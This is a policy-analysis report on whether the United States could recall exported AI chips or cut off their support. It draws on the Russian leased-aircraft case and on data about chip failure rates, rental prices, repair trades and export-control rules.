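Chips usually go abroad by outright sale, and once the buyer owns them, the seller has no right to take them back. A contract can require the buyer to return the chips in certain circumstances, but if the buyer refuses, the seller has to sue to recover them. The Commerce Department approved purchases by G42 and Humain on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Its announcement does not mention any duty to return the chips.

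Under a lease, the supplier still owns the chips and can demand them back if the customer defaults. The United States has used leases for nuclear material, as in the 1970 *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* between the US Atomic Energy Commission and the Japanese government ("The World and Japan" Database). Ownership strengthens the supplier's legal case, but the supplier still needs a local court and police to enforce its claim.

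Many data-centre companies borrow to buy their chips, which gives the lender a claim on them too. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) examined the loans of three such companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, in *The Second Contract*. The loan terms forbid the companies to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, and the lenders rely mainly on the income from customer contracts. A recall would end that income, so lenders would probably charge more to finance chips that a government could recall, or insist on being repaid first.

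An American company can also own the chips and run the data centre itself. A US court or agency can then give orders to the company directly, and the company may be able to shut the chips down from abroad. But its staff still need the host government's permission to take the chips out of the country.

### What an order can achieve if the host refuses

A US court can order a company within its jurisdiction to return chips, and can fine it or seize its American assets if it disobeys. This could work against a private firm with a large US business. It is less promising when the host government backs the buyer, as *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports for both G42 and Humain. US law lets courts seize some commercial property of foreign states, but only if it is in the United States. To recover chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the claimant would need help from local courts.

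Export-control orders also do not authorise American officials to enter a foreign data centre, and even routine inspections abroad need the host country's permission. BIS can bar a company from receiving American goods and penalise others who service or trade in chips that the buyer obtained illegally, which can make the chips harder to repair, resell or move through friendly countries.

### The airliners that stayed in Russia

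When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying several hundred aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Western sanctions forced these companies to end the leases. Most had contracts under English law or similar legal systems, and Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty meant to help leasing companies and lenders repossess aircraft across borders. No such treaty covers data-centre equipment.

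In March 2022 Russia banned the export of the leased aircraft and let its airlines register them in Russia. The lessors were entitled to immediate possession as soon as the airlines defaulted, according to McGuireWoods, a law firm that represented one of them. But with "very few exceptions", the aircraft in the resulting court case never left Russia.

Lessors had more success repossessing aircraft that were outside Russia when the sanctions began. Russia's transport minister said in March 2022 that foreign authorities had seized 78 aircraft. AerCap, the largest lessor, recovered 22 of the roughly 135 aircraft it had leased to Russian airlines. Repossession worked mainly when an aircraft was at an airport in a country willing to help.

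BIS tried to make the remaining aircraft unusable. In March 2022 it listed about 100 that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US export rules, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them could face penalties. The warning discouraged flights to many countries but did not stop flights within Russia. Airlines took parts from grounded aircraft, used local repair shops and bought components through intermediaries in third countries. Customs records indicate the airlines imported at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts between May 2022 and June 2023. In 2025 most of the aircraft in the court case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), a group of London barristers.

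The lessors claimed on their insurance. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* puts the whole loss at more than 400 aircraft worth over $10 billion, the largest in aviation insurance history. The main London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, leased to 18 Russian airlines. AerCap owned 116 of the aircraft, according to ch-aviation. One of the six lessors settled during the trial.

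The insurers disagreed about whether the losses fell under "war risks" policies, which covered seizure by a government, or "all risks" policies, which covered other kinds of loss. In June 2025 the judge, Christopher Butcher, ruled that the lessors had lost the aircraft because of Russia's export ban, so the war-risks insurers had to pay (Insurance Journal, *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules*, 2025). AerCap was entitled to about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). It had hoped for more under its all-risks policy, which had no overall cap. In September the judge refused the insurers permission to appeal (Claims Journal, 2025). Separate claims under the Russian airlines' own policies were due for trial in late 2026, according to Vedder's *Success for aircraft lessors in Russian aircraft lessor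 policy claims*.

The ruling moved the loss from the lessors to the insurers and cost Russia nothing, but Russia did pay for some aircraft through settlements. In 2023, for example, AerCap received about $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and five engines that had been leased to Aeroflot and a subsidiary. Such settlements cleared up who owned the aircraft, which reduced the risk that a lessor would have them seized when they flew abroad.

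Chip suppliers would not have that advantage, because a rack never has to leave the host country to be useful. Chips are also easier to hide than airliners, which have registration numbers and which enthusiasts track in flight. A chip seller has usually given up ownership, so its legal position would be weaker than the lessors' was.

The Russian case may be too pessimistic in another respect. Western governments had already cut off Russia's supply of aircraft and parts, so it had little more to lose by keeping the airliners. A Gulf government that still expects hundreds of thousands of chips might return 35,000 to protect the rest of its order. The United States would have to demand the chips back while it still had deliveries to withhold.

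## How fast does an installed stock of chips lose its value?

How much a cut-off or recall would hurt a buyer depends on how its chips age. Arguments about the "lifespan" of AI chips often mix up three kinds of ageing: chips can stop working, they can keep working but earn less rent, or they can hold their rent but become a much smaller share of the world's computing power as other countries install newer ones. On the evidence so far, few chips fail permanently, rents for older chips rose during 2026, and a stock that receives no new deliveries loses more than half its share of world computing power every year.

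### How often chips break for good

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the best-known record of chip failures, from Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or roughly once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops, and faults in the GPUs' high-speed memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its GPUs a year.

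It almost certainly lost far fewer. In this kind of training all the GPUs work in step, so a fault in one halts the whole job. Software then restarts the job from its last saved state, and the GPU at fault may need only a reset. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work just three times in the 54 days, and the job spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. The number of interruptions also rises with the number of chips in the job, even if every chip is as reliable as before.

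One bad machine can also stop a job repeatedly. In a newer record from Meta, of a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to only seven servers (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Other stops came from software bugs, maintenance and system faults that a reboot cleared. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Llama 3's training had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so Meta's clusters seem to have become more reliable.

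*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an even starker example from the Chinese company ByteDance, which detected 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months. That is about four failures per GPU, yet the machines still spent 97% of the time on useful training, so clearly not every failure required a replacement GPU.

Interruptions do slow training. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a job on 100,000 GPUs. If each restart takes 10 minutes, the job makes progress only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the GPUs keep working while the affected group restarts. A buyer with poor software could therefore lose half the value of its cluster in a very large training job without losing any chips.

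*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a field study of the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, is a better guide to permanent losses. It covers 855 days of logs from 848 Nvidia A40 and A100 GPUs. The logs contain 63,253 errors, or about 75 per GPU, but more than half came from one defective GPU. When a GPU failed, the operators usually waited for other jobs on the machine to finish and then rebooted it. They replaced the GPU only if the reboot did not work.

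Six GPUs had memory errors too large for the hardware to correct, and four had failures in the mechanism that swaps in spare memory. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced these. Another four had memory errors that spread beyond the program that encountered them. Even if these were 14 different GPUs and all were replaced, the loss would be about 0.7% a year.

The Delta figure may be too low for a busy commercial data centre, because the study does not count every replacement and Delta's A100s were in use only about half the time. But most of the serious memory faults appeared while the operators were still testing the machine, and chips that a buyer has been running for a year are past that stage.

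According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported higher hardware failure rates on its AI clusters, at 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Repaired machines go back into service, so this is not a rate of permanent loss either, but it could become one if the vendor stopped making repairs.

Nobody seems to have published good data on how often AI chips fail in their sixth or seventh year. In 2024 an unnamed Google architect estimated that data-centre GPUs last one to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, but that now looks too short. Nvidia's finance chief has said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used, and analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro say the same of Google chips that are seven or eight years old. However, these are the chips that survived, and neither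 statement includes the number that had failed by then.

For a chip buyer planning for a cut-off, 1% a year is a reasonable estimate of losses with good maintenance, and 9% is a pessimistic one. Talvia's reactor would stop within about a year of its last refuelling if it had no spare fuel. By contrast, even at 9% annual losses, more than 90% of Talvia's chips would still be running after a year, and losing half would take over seven years.

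### The case that old chips soon become worthless

A chip that still works can lose most of its value if nobody wants to pay for it. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of hiding this loss. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and many used five or six years for AI chips, though Nvidia was releasing a new design roughly every year. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that Burry called the long schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that the companies would understate the cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

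Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, for $4 billion. If it spreads that cost over six years, it records $667 million a year. If it uses three years instead, it records $1.33 billion a year, so its annual profit during those three years is $667 million lower. This choice doesn't affect the chips themselves. An accounting life is the company's forecast of how long equipment will be worth using, and chips can keep working after it ends.

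In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 note from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Mihir Kshirsagar doubted that there were enough buyers for used AI chips. Nvidia had said that chips can move to new uses as they age, from training models to running finished ones (known as inference) and then to general scientific computing. But Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $115 billion a year, and the market for used chips was a fraction of that size. Anyone who bought a used H100 would also need power, cooling and skilled staff, and the companies that had these were mostly the ones trying to get rid of old chips.

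Rental prices seemed to support this. The rent for an H100 had fallen by about 70%, from a peak of more than $8 an hour to around $2.50, and was $2.10 on one index by mid-December. An A100 rented for $1.35 an hour. Kshirsagar inferred that owners were covering little more than their running costs.

If a data centre has a fixed supply of power, every old chip uses power that a newer chip could use to earn more, so the owner may scrap a chip that still works. But a buyer under a cut-off cannot get newer chips, so it has no reason to free up power for them. It will keep an old chip running as long as the work is worth more than the running costs. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with staff and building costs added, the chip's rental price could fall a long way before such a buyer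 switched it off.

Alpine Macro argued that fears about depreciation were overstated. It said that better software had made the A100 two to three times faster than at its launch, and that inference often does not need the latest hardware because a company can use more old chips instead.

### Rents in 2026

The rental market soon reversed, with the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rising from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, surveys more than 100 market participants for its price index. It also helps arrange some rentals, so it has an interest in the market, but other sources show rents rising too.

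Prices were higher by the autumn. Jeong (2026) reported on the South Korean news site iNews24 that the H100 price published by Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, had risen by 22% in a month. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index with a sample of 36 advertised prices and found a gap of 79 cents an hour.

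| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn's cloud rental price (Jeong) |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's cloud rental price (Jeong) |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions with specialist cloud companies (EconoTimes) |
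| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price (EconoTimes) |

The rows mix public list prices with contract prices. Large customers negotiate long contracts in private and usually pay less per hour than customers who rent a few chips at list price. The apparent fall between September and October may therefore come only from the change of measure. Contract prices rose 38% over the winter.

Older chips were in demand too. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though capacity had grown by 13%. The A100's price rose by 20% over the same months. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the data-centre company CoreWeave had signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Nvidia went on selling the A100 for years, though, so CoreWeave's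 own chips may be less than nine years old by then. The company had earlier re-let a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when a contract ended.

One reason the A100 has stayed competitive is that some newer AI models suit it. Ornn calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its network for each word. At full use, an A100 produced a million output tokens (short pieces of text) for $0.12, compared with $0.27 on an H100. The two figures come from different test set-ups, so the true gap may be smaller. The H100 was slightly cheaper on a model that uses its whole network.

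### How much of this is scarcity?

A shortage of computing power probably caused most of the increase in H100 rents in 2026. The chip itself had not changed, and better software alone would hardly have raised its rent by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that demand jumped while supply was held up. Programs that write code and carry out other long tasks used far more computing power, as did tools for making images and video. Meanwhile, a steep rise in memory prices made new servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or dropped their plans. By March, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Jeong likewise reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newest chips had turned back to the H100.

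Rents can fall when a shortage ends, as H100 rents did by about 70% after an earlier shortage in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis expected prices to keep rising, but named three things to watch: how quickly new GB300 clusters start up, whether the shortage of chips and memory gets worse, and whether the revenue of the leading AI companies keeps growing.

The price of a long rental contract gives some idea of how fast the market expects rents to fall. Ornn estimates the hourly price of renting a chip for five years and for one month. The five-year price is 60% of the one-month price for an H100 and 54% for the newer B200. These figures imply that the price for the last two of the five years alone is 47% of the one-month price for the H100 and 31% for the B200. They are analysts' estimates, not necessarily prices at which anyone can trade, but they suggest that rents for today's chips will fall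 by half or more within about four years. The A100's five-year price is 80% of its one-month price, perhaps because its rent had already fallen so far.

By late November, rental prices still showed no clear sign of a change in direction. In one week, the price of renting a B300 fell by 5.7% while the price of renting a B200 rose by 4.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 rental prices also rose.

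The evidence from 2026 refutes the claim that an AI chip is nearly worthless after three years, but it doesn't show that six years is a safe assumption, because no large stock of H100s has yet gone through a glut at that age.

### The rest of the world keeps buying

Even if all of Talvia's chips work and rents stay high, Talvia can fall behind because other countries keep adding chips, and the new ones are faster.

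Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the measure is imperfect because it relies on paper specifications, and actual performance can differ.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The installed total has grown at a similar pace, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. By 31 March 2026 the world had the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*.

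Part of the growth comes from better chips. A 2025 study by Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and the number of chips in them by a factor of 1.6, according to a newsletter summary, Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. Performance per chip was therefore growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. It jumps when a new model arrives. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the manufacturer Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, so the average chip shipped became about 20% more powerful in three months.

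These figures may understate how quickly an old chip falls behind. Running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Newer systems have improved a lot in both. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for basic arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### Talvia's 100,000 chips after a cut-off

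This example assumes that Talvia's 100,000 chips are H100s and that the United States ended deliveries on 31 March 2026. Talvia then had about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. The table assumes that Talvia receives no new chips from anyone and that the world total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Time since the last delivery | Working chips, 1% lost a year | Working chips, 9% lost a year | Share of world total, 1% lost a year | Share of world total, 9% lost a year |
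|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| One year | 99,000 | 91,000 | 0.20% | 0.18% |
| Three years | 97,000 | 75,400 | 0.031% | 0.024% |
| Five years | 95,100 | 62,400 | 0.0049% | 0.0032% |

After five years at the lower failure rate, Talvia still has nearly all its chips but only about a hundredth of its original share. Growth elsewhere has cut the share by a factor of 98, and failures have cut it by a factor of 1.05. Even a failure rate of 9% a year would cut it by a factor of only 1.6, so failures have little effect on Talvia's position relative to the rest of the world.

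Growth of 2.5 times a year may not last five years. It would bring the world total to about two billion H100-equivalents, which would need enormous amounts of power, money and factory capacity. If the total grew only 1.5 times a year, Talvia's share after five years would still fall to 0.063% at the lower failure rate, an eighth of where it started, or to 0.041% at the higher rate, a twelfth of where it started.

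The loss of value looks smaller when measured by performance per chip. If that performance grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, a new chip will do the work of about ten H100s after five years. Talvia's 95,100 working chips would then match about 9,500 new ones, and 62,400 would match about 6,200, either of which a rival could buy in one modest order.

How much this matters depends on what Talvia uses the chips for. If it uses them to translate documents, read medical scans and answer civil servants' questions, they can do nearly as much of that work in year five as in year one. They may even do more if software improves as much as it did for the A100 and Talvia can still get it. If Talvia wants to train models that compete with the world's best, the chips will be of little use for that within a few years.

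### How ageing changes the two threats

The more slowly chips lose their value, the longer Talvia can rely on its installed stock after a cut-off, and the more it would lose in a recall, because the recalled chips would still have years of useful work left in them.

If Talvia rents out each chip 85% of the time at $2.74 an hour, it earns about $2.0 billion in the first year before running costs. In the slow-ageing case, 1% of the chips fail each year and rents fall by 10% a year, which is close to Ornn's estimates for the A100. In the fast-ageing case, 9% of the chips fail each year and rents halve every year. Rents fell nearly that fast between the earlier shortage and late 2025.

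| Rental income, before running costs | Slow ageing | Fast ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Left to Talvia in year three of a cut-off | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Left to Talvia in year five of a cut-off | $1.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Lost over five years if a recall takes the chips at the start | $8.2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Lost in years four and five if a recall takes the chips after three years | $2.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

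After a five-year cut-off, Talvia would still have well over half its original income if its chips aged slowly, but less than a twentieth if they aged fast. An early recall would cost it billions of dollars in either case. But after three years of fast ageing, a recall would cost Talvia so little that the United States would hardly gain from demanding the chips.

Scarcity complicates this because it strengthens the threats of both recall and a supply cut-off. When chips are hard to find, a recall takes away something expensive, and Talvia struggles to replace future deliveries from another seller. A glut weakens both threats. Talvia's government cannot know in advance whether it will face a shortage or a glut, and chip rents have moved enough in a single year to shift the market from one to the other.

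The harm from each threat also depends on when it is carried out. A recall would usually harm Talvia most just after the chips are installed, when they have their whole working lives ahead of them. A cut-off would do almost no harm at that point, but the harm would grow with every generation of chips that Talvia could not buy. If Talvia only wants to keep today's services running, it could probably withstand a cut-off for years, as long as it can maintain the machines. If it wants to keep up with other countries, a cut-off would hurt it sooner, because its share of world computing power would fall by more than half in the first year.

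## Would installed chips keep working without the seller's parts, repairs and software?

Unlike a reactor, which uses up its fuel, an AI chip does not use up anything that only its seller can provide. A buyer who lost all support could therefore keep most of its chips running for years if it could repair them. Repairs matter more than replacement chips because many more chips break in ways a workshop can fix than fail permanently. Installed software would also keep working, but it would become less secure and less able to run new AI models.

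### What a cluster needs after delivery

Suppose Talvia has 100,000 H100s and no spare chips. All its foreign suppliers stop sending parts, technicians and updates for the H100s on the same day, but nobody tries to switch the chips off remotely.

| What the cluster needs | Who else can supply it | The day support stops | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their boards, including GPU memory | Used-chip dealers, or Talvia's own stripped machines | No change | A few per cent idle with good repairs, a fifth or more without | Up to a quarter idle with good repairs, half or more without |
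| Server memory, disks, power supplies | Many makers in several countries | No change | Little effect | Little effect |
| Network switches and optical links | Many makers for Ethernet and optics, only Nvidia for its own links | No change | Some machines cut off or slower | Talvia may have to rebuild part of the network |
| Fans, pumps and other cooling parts | Many makers, though some parts are custom-made | No change | Some repairs take longer | Talvia needs local copies of custom parts |
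| Warranty repair | Independent workshops | Stops | Broken machines pile up unless Talvia has its own repairers | Most warranties would have expired anyway |
| Firmware and drivers | Only Nvidia, for new versions | Keep working | A year of security fixes missing | Many known weaknesses unfixed |
| Programming libraries | Nvidia, and open-source projects for some | Keep working | Some new AI models need newer versions | Many do |
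| Paid enterprise licences | Open-source substitutes for much of the software | Help line closes | Many licences have expired | Talvia has switched or does without |

On the first day, Talvia loses only the services that people abroad were providing, such as technicians' visits, help lines and warranty replacements.

The GPU's memory is the hardest part to replace, because the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the processor. A workshop that cannot repair the memory has to replace the whole GPU. Ordinary server memory is easier to replace, because it plugs into a slot and Korean, American and Chinese companies all make it.

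Some network parts would be easier to replace than others. Chinese factories make a large share of the world's optical transceivers, the small modules that turn electrical signals into light. But many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network whose switches come almost entirely from Nvidia. Talvia could replace those switches with Ethernet switches from another company, though this might take months and slow down large training jobs.

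Nvidia's basic driver and programming tools are free, but it also sells enterprise software by subscription, and some of it checks for a valid licence. For example, the programs that divide one GPU among several virtual machines slow down without one. This would affect a cloud company that depends on these programs as soon as its licences ran out, but a laboratory that runs each job on whole GPUs might hardly notice.

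### Drivers and programming tools

Programs use the GPU through software called the driver. Programmers build those programs with a separate package, the CUDA Toolkit. Nvidia eventually drops old GPUs from new versions of the toolkit, so programmers can't use those versions to build programs for the old GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, this does not make the old GPUs "suddenly stop working". Programs built with an earlier version still run on any GPU that the driver supports.

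Nvidia has supported its older chips for many years. The P100 came out in 2016 and the V100 in 2017, according to *CUDA Toolkit vs Compute Capability Support*, a reference table for programmers. Nvidia dropped both from the CUDA toolkit in 2025, after nine and eight years, but plans to keep fixing their driver until mid-2028, which makes about 12 years of driver support for the P100 and 11 for the V100. If Nvidia treats the H100, released in 2022, like the V100, new toolkits will support it until about 2030 and new drivers until about 2033. A buyer who was cut off would lose these years of updates.

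Individual driver versions are supported for less time. Nvidia issues fixes for its regular data-centre versions for one year and for its long-term versions for three. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives June 2028 as the end date for R580, a long-term version. If Talvia was running R580 when the country lost support on 31 March 2026, it would have missed the update that NVIDIA (2026) released on 15 June, but its programs would still have run as they did in March.

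Losing security fixes matters most to an operator that rents computing power to strangers, because a hostile customer could use a known weakness to reach other customers' data. Careful customers might leave because of that risk. A government that runs its own programs on a closed network faces much less risk.

The lack of new software versions becomes a problem when Talvia wants to run a new AI model. Developers usually test their code with recent tools, so Talvia's programmers might have to rewrite parts of that code for older tools. Talvia would also miss speed improvements, which can be large over several years, as they were for the A100.

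Software is also the hardest kind of support to withhold because, unlike a spare GPU, it doesn't have to be shipped across a border. Anyone can download Nvidia's standard data-centre drivers. Nvidia could block Talvian internet addresses, but an engineer there could ask a friend abroad for a copy.

### China's repair trade

The best evidence that owners can keep chips running without the manufacturer comes from China, where companies have been repairing Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow them to buy. By mid-2025, about a dozen small firms offered such repairs, mostly of H100s and A100s, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years.

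One Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. A second firm can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the GPU's original price. The firms' repairs include fixing fans, circuit boards and GPU memory.

Owners have good reason to pay for repairs. An H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, so the first firm's repairs cost about 3% to 6% as much as another chip.

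Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, and the repair firms' customers evidently disagree. Some of their H100s and A100s had been running around the clock for years. Reuters does not report how many repairs succeed or how long repaired chips last.

Chinese industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If that is the average, 20% to 50% of GPUs need a repair each year. IBM's hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month, which also includes repairable faults, implies a similar rate of 24% to 60% a year. The Chinese estimate may be too high for a well-run data centre, because the sources mostly see heavily used and broken chips. But both estimates are far above the 1% to 9% a year assumed for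 permanent losses.

At IBM's rates, Talvia would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a month, enough work for four to ten workshops the size of the larger Shenzhen firm. At that firm's prices, the repairs would cost $34 million to $168 million a year. Talvia could afford this, because its chips earn about $2.0 billion a year in rent. Finding the technicians would be harder. Talvia would need a US licence to send controlled chips to Shenzhen, so it would probably have to bring in experienced repairers or train its own.

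### How long would spare chips last?

Now suppose Talvia bought 5,000 spare H100s before the cut-off, equal to 5% of its installed stock. It uses one whenever an installed chip fails and nobody can repair it.

| Failures that nobody can repair | How long 5,000 spares last | Chips running after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 5 years | 100,000 |
| 9% a year | Nearly 7 months | About 79,000 |
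| 2% a month | 2.5 months | About 51,000 |
| 5% a month | 1 month | About 17,000 |

The two monthly rates are calculated as if every hardware failure in IBM's figure permanently disabled a GPU. That is too pessimistic even for a buyer with no workshop, because some faults will be in a cable or power supply that the operator's own staff can replace. If Talvia's repairers can fix nine out of ten faults at the 5% rate, only 500 chips a month are beyond repair and the spares last ten months.

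Spares therefore help most when failures are rare. At a 9% annual failure rate, the 5,000 spares leave Talvia with only about 4,000 more working chips after three years than it would have without them. The spares cost $200 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, enough to pay for more than a year of repairs even at the highest rate.

Talvia can also strip some machines to repair others, as Russian airlines did with grounded aircraft. It has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. If it dismantles 625 of them, it gets 5,000 spare GPUs, along with power supplies, fans and network cards. This initially reduces its computing power by 5% but requires no foreign supplier. Servers that have already broken down are a better source, since one with a failed circuit board may still contain eight working GPUs.

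Stripping would be less efficient with GB300s, because a technician who cannot detach a single GPU has to swap the whole three-chip board.

### What US export rules allow

US rules treat support separately from new sales. The eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets an exporter send replacement parts without a new licence. The exporter may send one part for each part that needs replacing, and the old part must be destroyed or returned. The new part must not improve the equipment's performance. The exemption also covers replacements for whole defective units, but not for equipment that has worn out through normal use.

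The exemption generally does not let a buyer stockpile parts. An exporter may top up spares that were authorised for export with the original equipment, but may not send other parts to be kept for future use. Talvia would therefore need permission for its 5,000 extra chips when it placed its main order.

A similar exemption covers software. Under eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, an exporter can supply the minimum software needed to run lawfully exported equipment, the know-how to repair it, and bug fixes that add no new functions. Security fixes would often qualify, but a toolkit with new features might not. The December 2025 version of BIS's *License Exceptions* kept both exemptions open for advanced chips while closing many others for a long list of countries. BIS can withdraw either exemption without notice.

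Both exemptions depend on lawful exports, and the one for parts also requires that nobody has broken the conditions of the original licence. More broadly, BIS's *General Prohibitions* ban anyone from selling, storing, using or servicing a controlled item if they know that a violation, such as a breach of licence conditions, has occurred in connection with it. No exemption overrides this ban, which also binds foreign companies, according to BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*.

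Talvia's operator broke its licence conditions when it rented chips to a company from an arms-embargoed country. Any firm that knowingly repairs those chips could now be breaking US law, even if BIS has not revoked any licences. It could be unclear whether the ban covers all 100,000 chips or only the 25,000 that the tenant used. A server maker with American customers would probably refuse to repair any of them, while a small workshop with no American business might repair them anyway. The operator may also be breaking US law by keeping the chips running, but the United States would struggle to stop it.

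BIS has sometimes chosen not to interfere with installed chips. In May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign branches of companies based in arms-embargoed countries. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using or servicing their chips.

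The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power is stricter. It covers software and technology as well as chips, according to Morrison Foerster, and it applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. The threshold is computing power equivalent to about 760 H100s provided to companies from arms-embargoed countries, so Talvia's tenant was far above it. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The exemptions for parts and bug fixes generally do not override rules based on how a buyer uses the goods, so a data centre in this position may need a licence even for a driver update.

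### Why chip-making machines depend more on their maker

Chip factories depend much more on outside support. They use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers in layers, each of which must line up with those below it to within a few nanometres. The machines require constant maintenance, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls* (2024). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

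ASML says on its *Customer support* page that it fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, from stores near its customers. It also has employees in Chinese customers' factories, and TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that ASML would have to withdraw them if a maintenance ban took effect. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, reports that servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in about €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of ASML's sales.

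Members of Congress want to use this dependence through the MATCH Act, a bill that would end repairs, software updates and training for machines already installed in Chinese factories. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November.

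Even ASML does not fully control the servicing of machines it has sold. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, have installed and calibrated upgrades on older ASML machines in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. They could probably do some routine maintenance too, although keeping the chip's layers aligned is difficult.

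The main difference from AI chips is that there are far fewer machines. The consultancy CTS estimates that China has 343 of ASML's immersion machines, the most capable type the company has been allowed to sell there. Losing one would be like Talvia losing about 290 chips, and a factory with only a few machines could lose much of its output. A data centre has thousands of identical chips, so when one fails, the operator can move its work to another.

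Newer AI servers are harder to keep running than the H100 machines. A failure in an air-cooled server usually stops at most eight GPUs, but a serious coolant leak in a GB300 rack could stop 72. Only Nvidia designs the switches that connect the rack's GPUs. The operator also has to keep the coolant clean, because dirt or corrosion can block the narrow channels in the plates that cool the chips. A buyer who lost the supplier's technicians would need staff who understood plumbing and water chemistry as well as electronics.

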